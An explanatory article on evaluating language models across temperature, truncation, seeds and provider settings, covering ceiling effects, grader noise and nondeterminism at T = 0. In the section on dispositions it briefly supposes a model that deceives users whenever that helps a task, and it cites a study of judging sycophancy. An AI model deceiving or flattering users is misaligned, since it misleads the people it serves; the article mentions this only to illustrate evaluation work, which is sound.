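# What stable behavior across temperature, seeds and decoding methods shows about a language model

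## What do sampling settings change, and what do they leave alone?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program writes an answer by picking one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. *Sampling settings* control how it picks. They are the temperature, which makes the choice more or less random, the rules that exclude unlikely tokens, the decoding method and the random seed. Most settings leave some room for chance, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Evaluators therefore often repeat a test under several settings to see whether the result holds.

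Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether a city should ban private cars from its center, and tells it to answer yes, no or unsure. She does 20 runs at each of four temperatures. A run is one generation from a fixed model, prompt and set of sampling settings. The model answers "yes" in all 80 runs, so she reports that it favors the ban. She reasons that chance in the sampling is very unlikely to produce 80 identical answers, so the answer must be the model's own view.

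Tests like this are common. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), a model chose emotional expressions for characters in a simulated crowd, 40 times per condition at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. For face, gesture and voice, all 40 samples agreed at every temperature, and for movement, agreement fell only to 93%. The paper concludes that the simulation does not need a finely tuned temperature, which is a much weaker claim than the one the evaluator wants to make about car bans. How much more she can conclude depends on what temperature does to a model's output.

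### From token scores to words

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out the usual scheme. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, and so a program can generate text from left to right. At every step the network puts out one number per token in its vocabulary. This number, written z_i for token i, is the token's score, or *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T enters it as a divisor:

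p_T(i) = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1, the formula gives the probabilities that the model learned in training. The plainest method draws every token from these unmodified probabilities until an end-of-text token appears; *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls it ancestral sampling. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, which concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and flattens the distribution. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so by convention T = 0 means *greedy decoding*, which always takes the token with the highest score. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) caution in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* that providers implement temperature on their own scales, so T = 0.5 may not mean the same randomness in two companies'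 models.

We can show what the settings do by giving the three answers about the car ban scores of 2, 1 and 0 and ignoring every other token.

| Setting | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| T = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| T = 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
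| T = 1, min-p with base 0.1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| T = 1, min-p with base 0.2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |

The last four rows show truncation, which removes the least likely tokens and rescales the rest to sum to 100%. *Top-k* sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, here the best two. *Top-p* sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. Here p is 90%. "Yes" has a probability of only 66.5%, so the set also includes "no", which brings the total to 91.0%.

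*Min-p* sampling, as defined in *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), sets its cutoff relative to the most likely token. It multiplies that token's probability by a base value to get a threshold, discards every token below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities and samples from them. In the example, a base of 0.1 gives a threshold of 6.65%, which keeps "unsure" at 9.0%, while raising the base to 0.2 gives a threshold of 13.3%, which removes it.

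These settings interact because truncation usually comes after temperature scaling. At T = 2, the same top-p value of 0.9 would keep all three answers, since "yes" and "no" then add up to only 81.4%. At T = 0.5, even the lenient version of min-p would remove "unsure." An evaluator who sweeps temperature with top-p left on is therefore also changing where top-p cuts off the distribution.

Truncation matters more with a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens than the toy case suggests. Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling from the full distribution of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, produced incoherent text, because the unlikely tokens, though individually improbable, together had enough probability to derail a passage. Beam search, which looks for highly probable text by tracking several candidate continuations at once, produced repetitive loops.

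Nguyen and colleagues give the next-token probabilities for a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of." At T = 1, "light" has 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At T = 3, they have 34.4% and 8.1%, and most of the rest is spread over tokens that had almost none at T = 1. At T = 3, top-p raises "light" only to 38.2%, while min-p removes nearly all the other tokens and raises it to 80.9%. The probabilities change a lot, but "light" stays first and "sunlight" second under all these settings.

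### One distribution and no new situation

Temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens because, for any positive T, exp(z/T) rises with z. Truncation removes tokens from the bottom of the ranking, and greedy decoding picks the top one. All of these methods start from the same token scores for a given context. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which argues against making model output deterministic, states that the weights are fixed after training and that the same input always yields the same distribution, at least apart from rounding in the hardware.

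The evaluator can compute the other rows from the T = 1 row, without running the model again, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For T = 0.5, this means squaring 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which after rescaling gives the 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% in the table. If her model answers with a single token and she can see its probabilities, she can calculate from one pass through the network the same numbers that her 80 runs estimate. Whether the scores are lopsided enough to yield 80 matching answers depends on the log-odds margin, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities at T = 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 are too close together, since at T = 1 they give 20 "yes" answers in a row only about three times in ten thousand.

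In longer answers, each token drawn becomes part of the context for the next step, so a run that opens differently goes on to sample from scores that a greedy run never reaches. As a result, temperature can change the order of final answers even though it preserves the order of tokens at each step. For example, a model that reasons before it answers might have four ways to begin. One has a probability of 40% and always ends in "yes," and the other three have 20% each and always end in "no." Greedy decoding gives "yes" every time. If temperature acts only on the choice of opening, the answer is "yes" in 57% of runs at T = 0.5 and only 40% at T = 1.

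So agreement across temperatures is somewhat more informative when the model writes out its reasoning first, because different chains of reasoning have led to the same answer. But every sample still starts from the same prompt. Changing a sampling setting changes how likely each continuation of that prompt is. It doesn't create a new situation by rewording the question, reordering the options, giving the model another role or raising the stakes.

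Changing the prompt can affect a model's answers far more than changing the temperature. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models 225 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and scored the values that the models' choices expressed. They ran each scenario 30 or 50 times at T = 0, then retested eleven of the models at the temperature their vendors recommend. None of the eleven models' value scores changed significantly. But a model's score varied by 0.07 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the four roles in the test (adviser, agent, someone choosing on another's behalf, and judge of another's conduct). Each role had its own scenarios, 28 for each of the two value scales, so the scenarios may explain part of that difference. Both the role and the scenario are part of the prompt, so resampling answers to a single prompt would not have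 revealed the difference.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, in which one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, ranked fifteen countries on six traits. The rankings at each of five lower temperatures correlated at 0.976 or higher with the rankings at T = 1. At each temperature tested, however, the deployment context made a statistically significant difference in 22 to 31 of 60 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about three.

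An unchanging answer can also come from a bias unrelated to the question. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of models as booking agents, found five models that chose options by their position in the list. Four of them still did so at T = 0.7. If the evaluator of the car ban had always listed "yes" first, a model with this bias could have given her all 80 answers.

### Two kinds of seed

Evaluators also report that a result is "stable across seeds," which has two quite different meanings. A *sampling seed* is the number that starts the pseudo-random draws during generation. With everything else fixed, the program should make the same draws whenever the seed is reused, and a new seed gives new draws from the same distribution. Using twenty sampling seeds at one temperature therefore means running the model twenty times. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the seed should have no effect.

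A training seed sets the random parts of training, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Training again with a new seed produces a different network that scores tokens differently. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers commonly repeat training with different random choices and report the aggregate, but that a trained model is typically run only once per input. A behavior that recurs across training seeds is evidence about the training procedure, while one that recurs across sampling seeds is evidence about how one trained model responds to one prompt. Below, "seed" means the sampling seed unless otherwise noted.

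### Three things that can stay the same

"The result did not change" can mean that the text was identical, that the text received the same label (such as "yes" or "refusal"), or that the average score over a set of questions was the same. *Invariance* here means that one of these stays the same when sampling settings change. Identical texts get the same label if the labeling is consistent, and unchanged labels guarantee an unchanged average. But different texts can get the same label, and individual labels can change without changing the average. The table gives invented replies to two questions under two settings.

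| Replies to question 1 | Replies to question 2 | Identical text? | Same label? | Same average share of "yes"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." / "Yes." | "No." / "No." | Yes | Yes | Yes, 50% |
| "Yes." / "I would say yes." | "No." / "Probably not." | No | Yes | Yes, 50% |
| "Yes." / "No." | "No." / "Yes." | No | No | Yes, 50% |

In the bottom row the model has reversed itself on both questions, and the average has not registered it.

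Even with fixed settings, a model's wording can vary between runs while its chosen answer stays the same. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times each at T = 0 with a fixed seed. For each task, they counted the questions on which all ten replies matched character for character, and separately those on which all ten chose the same option. On a task that asks for the humorous edit of a band or film title, with a few solved examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of the 250 questions, but it did not produce ten identical replies to any of them. On college mathematics, its choices varied too, and it chose the same option in all ten runs on only half the questions.

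Whether two replies get the same label depends on the scoring rule. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, told models to answer arithmetic problems with only a number, but scored the first whole number in each reply and ignored any other text. Under that rule, the accuracy of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, hardly changed across four settings from greedy decoding to T = 1 (30.4%, 30.1%, 30.4% and 30.3%). Only 57 to 59% of its replies contained just a number, so a stricter rule would have given a different accuracy and perhaps a different trend.

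Averages can hold steady across temperatures while individual answers shift, as they did in a survey experiment by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues. They described real respondents to a European opinion survey to several models and had the models answer questions about artificial intelligence in those people's place, on a scale from 1 to 4. They then regenerated the whole sample for three models at T = 0.2 and T = 1 and compared it with the original at T = 0.5. No average moved by more than about 0.02 points. Matched person by person, the new scores correlated with the old at between 0.838 and 0.970, which is high but leaves many simulated respondents with changed scores. A model's average is therefore more reliable across these temperatures than its answers for a particular person.

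Significance tests do not always show whether individual answers stayed the same. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 on 1,094 questions for four recent models, and the share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. McNemar's test, which is a paired test, found no significant change. It measures whether more questions switched in one direction than the other, so if fifty answers became right and fifty became wrong, it would find no significant change. The result supports the paper's claim that its conclusions about recall hold at both temperatures, but it does not show how many individual answers stayed the same.

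Joshi and colleagues draw a similar three-way distinction. Their strictest level, bitwise determinism, requires bit-for-bit identical output. Their weakest, semantic stability, requires the same meaning or task outcome, which is close to sameness of label. The middle level, distributional reproducibility, requires repeated runs of one configuration to produce each outcome with the same frequency. This is stricter than requiring equal averages, since two very different spreads of answers can have the same mean. It suits repeated runs at one setting better than comparisons between settings, because changing the temperature alters the frequencies by design. The frequencies will look the same at T = 0.5 and T = 1 only where one answer already has nearly all the probability.

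### What the evaluator wants to know

A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way over a stated range of situations. When we say a model has one, we are predicting how it will act across that range, including in situations nobody has tested.

Evaluators care about a model's tendencies because they help predict its behavior after release. No test can cover every conversation the model will have, and measuring its abilities does not settle how it will behave in them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. A model that can deceive its users but almost never does calls for different precautions than one that deceives them whenever it would help with a task. The paper cites the European Union's AI Code of Practice among the sources that recommend considering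 propensities when explaining and predicting AI behavior.

Greedy decoding (T = 0) removes most of the sampling variation, but it also hides how strongly a model favors its answer. An answer the model would give 66.5% of the time looks the same as one it would give 99.9% of the time. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, used this setting to test eight models on forced choices between values such as security and universalism, reasoning that "deterministic settings isolate structural preferences from stochastic sampling variation."

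Lee's own measurements show that testing at a single setting can also miss how much a model's choices depend on the story used to present a dilemma. When Lee repeated a subset of the questions three to four weeks later, the models made the same choice 91.7 to 98.6% of the time. Each dilemma also came in five versions, which kept the same values and circumstances but used a new story written by the model. All five choices agreed in only 57.4 to 69.2% of cases. Part of this gap arises because five choices are less likely to agree than two. If each version independently produced the model's usual choice with one fixed probability, the five-way figures would correspond to agreement between roughly 81 and 87% of pairs. This is still below the retest figures, so a new story changed the choice more often than repeating the question did.

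The evaluator with 80 matching answers has tested one wording of one question, with one list of options and no stated role for the model. Her results support the claim that this prompt will keep producing "yes" at these temperatures. To show that the model favors car bans, she would also need to test other wordings, other cities, and requests where car bans come up without a question about them.

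## Does a change of settings always reach the model?

The evaluator who collected 80 matching answers about car bans assumed she had tested four temperatures. If the company serving the model discarded the temperature in her requests, she ran a single setting 80 times, and the agreement between her four groups of answers is not evidence that the model is stable across temperatures. Differing answers would not prove that a higher temperature took effect either, because hosted models often produce different texts even at T = 0.

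### What providers do with the parameters

Most evaluators outside the AI companies use commercial models through an API, which lets a program send a prompt and settings to the provider's servers. The provider may apply the temperature in a request, reject the request, or ignore the temperature and answer anyway.

Anthropic rejects requests with non-default sampling settings on many of its Claude models. Requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 return an error if they set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. In an October 2026 entry in its *Release notes*, Anthropic warns developers that these parameters can also cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, and in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* it tells them to leave all three out. Some older models still accept other values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidently does, since a November 2026 release note on watermarks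 mentions requests to it with non-default values.

An error at least alerts the evaluator. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, states in its documentation for Opus 4.7 that the same three parameters "will be ignored." A temperature sweep sent directly to Anthropic would fail, but the same sweep sent through OpenRouter would finish with every request run at the default temperature, and its results would look perfectly stable across temperatures.

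OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released in 2025, also restrict temperature. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer quotes the error that a temperature of 0.2 produces ("Only the default (1) value is supported") and advises others to delete the parameter. Deleting it gets the code running again, but a test program that does this automatically after an error will turn a temperature sweep into repeated runs at T = 1.

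Sometimes the restriction depends on another setting. According to a table that users compiled in another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling parameters, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none." An evaluator can therefore vary GPT-5.2's temperature only with reasoning off, and the results may not hold when reasoning is on.

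### What outsiders can still vary

An evaluator who cannot set the temperature can still repeat the request at the provider's default. GPT-5's temperature could not be set in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), so the model wrote test cases for the same 43 requirements three times. Its success rate was close to 96% each time. The number of valid test cases stayed the same across all three runs for 33 of the requirements and changed for the other ten.

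Repeated sampling measures variation at only one temperature. If the default is T = 1 and the answer is a single token, those samples are enough to estimate the answer rates at every other temperature with the formula in the previous section. This does not work for models that reason before answering.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, always has reasoning on. Developers can choose among five effort levels, change the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), or switch to another version of the model. None of these is a substitute for temperature. A different effort level changes how deeply the model reasons before its final answer, and a different system prompt changes the situation it responds to. This is often an advantage for an evaluator interested in dispositions, because an answer that stays the same from the lowest effort to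 the highest has held up under a change that a temperature sweep doesn't make.

The effort setting, however, defaults to medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's guide. A request that omits the setting succeeds on both models, so an evaluator who compares them this way may be measuring the difference in effort as well as the difference between the models.

Evaluators who need full control over sampling can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Even then, a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical texts.

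### Why the text can vary at T = 0

*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT wrote different programs in response to the same request at T = 0, and described the reason as "still controversial." Two investigations in 2025 traced this kind of variation to rounding.

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model's token scores are the result of many long sums, each with rounding errors of this kind.

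The order of additions can depend on how busy the server is. Providers process many users' requests together in a *batch* to use their processors efficiently, and the batch is larger when the server is busier. Each core of the processor can do whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results. As a result, the same prompt can get slightly different scores at different times of day.

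In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed that the operations a model uses to generate text normally add numbers in a fixed order. It also showed that a graphics processor (GPU) repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times with identical results. These findings corrected an older explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of additions from run to run. The lab quoted that explanation from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which had appeared a few months earlier. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers, but an individual user cannot control or predict the other requests in the set.

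Such small differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model's answers to the same question diverged at a choice between "know" and "have." In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

The log-odds margin between the two words had shrunk from about 0.125 to almost zero. The model was running in BF16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the scores lay in that range, rounding one of them to the next available value would explain the whole change.

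A flipped token then becomes part of the context for every later token. Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0 to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York," as Feynman's birthplace and the other 8 with "New York City." Later splits produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. When the lab replaced the standard routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical.

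That first split hardly changed the meaning, but a split can have larger consequences in a long chain of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. The two models without extended reasoning had standard deviations below 2 points on the same problems.

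The size of the test also mattered. On MATH500, another mathematics test, the standard deviation of the reasoning model's accuracy was only 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in the text. With the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, only 2.2% of its answers diverged.

Hosted services show similar effects. In the ten-run test at T = 0 described earlier, Atil and colleagues also found that accuracy on some tasks differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst run. Results on individual questions varied most for Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics with solved examples in the prompt, where it got 75% of the questions right in at least one run but only 3% right in all ten. When the researchers ran Llama-3-8B, another of the models, on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its output was deterministic. This supports the view that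 the serving system causes much of the variation, although they could not inspect the commercial systems.

An evaluator who hosts a model can remove most of this noise, but the model will run more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on the lab's work and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Results can still differ between types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a method that also makes results identical across GPU types.

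*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes a way to measure the leftover randomness for users who can't change the serving system. A system's *background temperature* is the temperature at which a noise-free system would vary as much as the real one does at T = 0. The measure is useful for comparing services, but it shouldn't be taken too literally, because rounding affects only near-ties, while a positive temperature gives every token some chance. If one answer has 90% and another 10%, small rounding errors will never reverse them, but sampling at T = 0.5 will pick the weaker answer about 1.2% of the time.

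### The grader has settings too

Many evaluations use a second language model to grade the tested model's responses, for example as safe or unsafe. Even if the evaluator sets the tested model's temperature correctly, the grader may run at a setting she never chose.

In September 2025, Japan's AI Safety Institute released aisev, an open-source evaluation program that it describes as a practical implementation of its guides to safety evaluation (Japan AISI, 2026). *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found that aisev called its grader without specifying a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the grader's verdicts changed on responses near the boundary between pass and fail, with disagreement on a single item reaching about 50%.

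Setting the grader to T = 0 helped but did not solve the problem. Tamba made 690 API calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Even with top-k set to 1, which amounts to greedy decoding, one or two of seven items close to the pass mark still received different verdicts. Greedy decoding therefore cannot guarantee a reproducible verdict on borderline items, but this figure is not an error rate for ordinary responses. Tamba also notes that temperature can no longer be set on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so even the partial remedy of T = 0 is unavailable on those models.

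Like aisev, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) used a grader at the default temperature. It lists a temperature of 0 for its main judge but the API default of 1.0 for the external Claude judge that it used as a check. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which model judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at T = 0 but as little as 70% at T = 1.

Random grading errors can also make a real effect of temperature look smaller. Suppose a model's true rate of unsafe responses rises from 30% at one temperature to 50% at another, and the grader reverses one verdict in five at random. The measured rates will then average 38% and 50%, so the 20-point difference shrinks to 12. If the grader reversed half its verdicts, both rates would average 50% and the difference would disappear. An evaluator could mistake the smaller or missing difference for stability in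 the model.

### A check to run first

Before interpreting a flat result, the evaluator should confirm that the setting can change the output at all. She can do this with a prompt known to produce high *entropy*, meaning that the model spreads its probability over many possible outputs. A request for the first sentence of a story may work, but she should verify the spread from the token probabilities or from runs on a system known to apply the settings. She should then send the prompt through the same provider, model and code as the real test, at the lowest and highest temperatures in her sweep.

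The probability should be spread across several answers, but unevenly. If a model gives "heads" and "tails" 50% each, the temperature formula leaves both at 50% for every positive T, so a working setting would appear to have no effect. The three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the previous section would work better. In 40 runs at each setting, "yes" should appear about 35 times at T = 0.5 and 20 times at T = 2. If the provider ignored the parameter and ran everything at T = 1, a gap that large would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

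For longer outputs, two simple measures from Messina and Scotta's procedure are the share of identical replies and the position of the first token at which replies differ. In their pilot, a small model running locally gave 32 replies of up to 32 tokens to each of 200 questions at a range of temperatures. All replies to a question matched at T = 0, and most were unique at T = 1. Short replies are best for checking whether a setting took effect, because rounding alone can produce dozens of different texts after 1,000 tokens. This happened in the Feynman test, although those replies all shared their first 102 tokens. Replies sampled from a high-entropy prompt at T = 1 should usually differ much sooner.

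The seed should be checked separately. At T = 1, repeating a seed should usually reproduce at least the opening of a reply, and changing the seed should often change the opening. If replies with the same seed differ as much as replies with different seeds, the provider is probably ignoring the parameter.

The same approach works for a grader, with borderline responses in place of the open-ended prompt. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports such a test, in which a model judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1). The average standard deviation of a response's five scores rose from 0.07 to 0.59 to 1.01, so the temperature was clearly taking effect. The correlation between the judge's average scores and the intended level of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) stayed at about 0.88 at all three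 temperatures. Because the individual scores changed, the steady correlation is evidence that the judge's ranking holds up under sampling noise.

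## How strongly must a model favor an answer before temperature stops mattering?

Changing the temperature can leave a model's answers unchanged even when the setting is applied correctly. This happens when the model favors one answer so strongly that the others remain very unlikely at every temperature tested. We can calculate how strong that preference must be from the simplest case, in which there are only two possible answers.

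Suppose a model replies to the car-ban question with a single token, "yes" or "no," and favors "yes." In the softmax formula both probabilities have the same denominator, so their ratio is exp((z_yes - z_no) / T). At T = 1, the logarithm of this ratio is the log-odds margin, m. At any other temperature the log-odds are m/T, and converting them back into a probability gives

p_T(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(-m / T))

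An evaluator who knows only the probability p at T = 1 can find the margin as m = ln(p / (1 - p)).

| Probability at T = 1 | Margin m | At T = 0.2 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 88.4% | 69.2% | 55.1% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 98.6% | 84.5% | 60.4% |
| 90% | 2.20 | over 99.9% | 98.8% | 75.0% |
| 99% | 4.60 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90.9% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96.9% |

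An answer with a probability of 99.9% at T = 1 falls only to 96.9% at T = 2, while one with 70% at T = 1 ranges from 98.6% at T = 0.2 to 60.4% at T = 2. The required margin therefore depends on the highest temperature in the sweep. To keep its favored answer at 99% or more, the model needs a margin of at least 4.6 times that temperature. A probability of 99% at T = 1 is enough if the sweep stops there, but a sweep up to T = 2 requires a margin of 9.2, or 99.99% at T = 1.

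Runs at low temperatures add little evidence, because lowering the temperature always makes the favored answer more frequent. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time at T = 1, there is about a 75% chance that it will answer "yes" in all 20 of 20 runs at T = 0.2. At T = 1, that chance is less than 0.1%.

### Ceiling and floor effects

The table's bottom rows barely move because probabilities near 0 or 1 change little when the log-odds change. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by about that amount times p(1 - p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.001 at 99.9%. If a new wording lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 1, a rate of 50% drops to 26.9% and 90% drops to 76.8%, while 99% drops only to 97.3% and 99.9% to 99.7%. A few dozen runs would show the first two drops but probably not the others.

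This is a *ceiling effect*, and very unlikely answers show a matching floor effect. If an answer has a probability of 0.1% at T = 1, that probability rises to 3.1% at T = 2 and falls to about one in a million at T = 0.5.

Temperature scales the log-odds, so it also has no effect on an exact tie. Around T = 1, a small change in temperature has the largest effect on the favored answer's rate when that rate is about 82%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) generalizes this result to any number of options. The entropy of a single choice never falls as temperature rises, and how fast it rises depends on the variance of the token scores, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If one token has nearly all the probability, this variance is close to zero and the entropy hardly changes.

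Grover suggests that two instruction-tuned models kept their arithmetic accuracy from greedy decoding to T = 1 because they concentrated their probability on their preferred answers. A model that gives an answer 99% probability will nearly always pick it even at T = 1, where temperature does not sharpen the distribution. The accuracy of OLMoE-7B, a base model with no instruction tuning, fell from 5.8% to 3.8% over the same range. Grover suggests that this model spread its probability over many continuations.

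Ceiling effects can hide the prompt's influence as well as temperature's. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a shopper choosing between two brands of diapers. Huggies cost 30 cents each, and the price of Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents, with 1,000 runs at each price. Below 30 cents, GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers, so changing the price within that range made almost no visible difference. The choices were most evenly split at 34 cents, where GPT-4o chose Pampers in about half the runs.

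Greedy decoding makes the problem worse. Sun and Zhang imagine two price cuts. The first raises the probability of Pampers from 1% to 49%, and the greedy choice is still Huggies. The second raises it from 49% to 51%, and the greedy choice becomes Pampers. The log-odds change by about 4.6 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, so a greedy test would miss a shift more than fifty times as large as the one it detects.

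When a model favors an answer by a smaller margin, temperature noticeably changes the measurement. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) measures how much a model's political positions differ when it takes on different personas. In the four largest models tested, these differences shrank steadily as the temperature rose from 0 to 2, because higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly over the answer options. The decline was much steeper in the Qwen models than in the other family.

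### Truncation can hide the other answer

The calculation so far assumes that the program samples from the whole distribution. With truncation, a moderate margin can look like an enormous one.

Suppose "yes" has a 92% probability at T = 1 and "no" has 8%, a margin of only 2.4, and the evaluator has left top-p at 0.9. "Yes" alone reaches the 90% target, so top-p discards "no" and every run produces "yes." At T = 2, if the program applies temperature before top-p, the probability of "yes" falls to 77%. Top-p then keeps "no" as well, and it appears in about 23% of runs. "No" never appears up to a temperature of about 1.11. Just above that, it abruptly starts appearing in about 10% of runs. A sweep that ended at T = 1 would produce only "yes."

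The result also depends on the software. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature before truncation, while llama.cpp truncates first by default. With llama.cpp's order, top-p removes "no" from the T = 1 distribution before temperature is applied, so "no" never appears at any temperature. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model at T = 2 with the same top-p value and get different results, 100% "yes" with llama.cpp's order and 77% with the other.

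The order seems to matter less for accuracy at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tried both orders for top-p and min-p and found differences of at most 4 percentage points at T = 0.7 and T = 1. The order could still have a larger effect on a particular minority answer.

Some truncation rules keep the same tokens at every temperature, whether they are applied before or after temperature scaling. Top-k does this because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens. Top-nσ, which keeps the tokens whose scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score, does too. *Top-nσ* (2024) proves that the same tokens always pass, because temperature divides the gaps between scores and the standard deviation of the scores by the same number.

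Roush and colleagues found that top-nσ with n = 1 kept a median of one token per step at both T = 1 and T = 2. When only one token is left, temperature cannot change the choice. They recommend the rule because it keeps text coherent, and it does this well. In their tests at T = 2, an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B fixed 51 of 100 reported bugs in real software with top-nσ and none with top-p. An evaluator learns much less about how strongly a model favors an answer from stability under top-nσ, because at most steps the rule would produce that stability whatever the margin.

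### The long tail and long texts

High temperatures also raise all the tokens that are neither "yes" nor "no," even if these have almost no probability at T = 1.

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 99.9% at T = 1. If a single rival has the remaining 0.1%, the two-answer formula gives "yes" 96.9% at T = 2. If that 0.1% is instead spread evenly over 100,000 tokens, "yes" falls to about 9%. An even spread is the worst case, and real tails are uneven, but Roush and colleagues' counts suggest that the effect is large in practice. The median number of tokens that top-p needed to reach 90% of the probability rose from 2 at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2. The ratio of "yes" to "no" still follows the two-answer formula, but most of the output is neither.

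In La Rosa's tests, thirteen open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark after writing out their reasoning, with no truncation of the sampling distribution. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy, while the other seven lost at most 10. In those six, the share of replies that ran to the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but the models didn't give more wrong answers.

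Readable answers can look stable even when a model's output collapses in this way. For three of the six models, the replies that finished at T = 1.3 were within a point of greedy decoding's accuracy on the same questions. An evaluator who discarded the unreadable replies would have seen little change in these models, even though those replies made up much of the output. Evaluators should report the share of unreadable replies at each temperature along with the answers.

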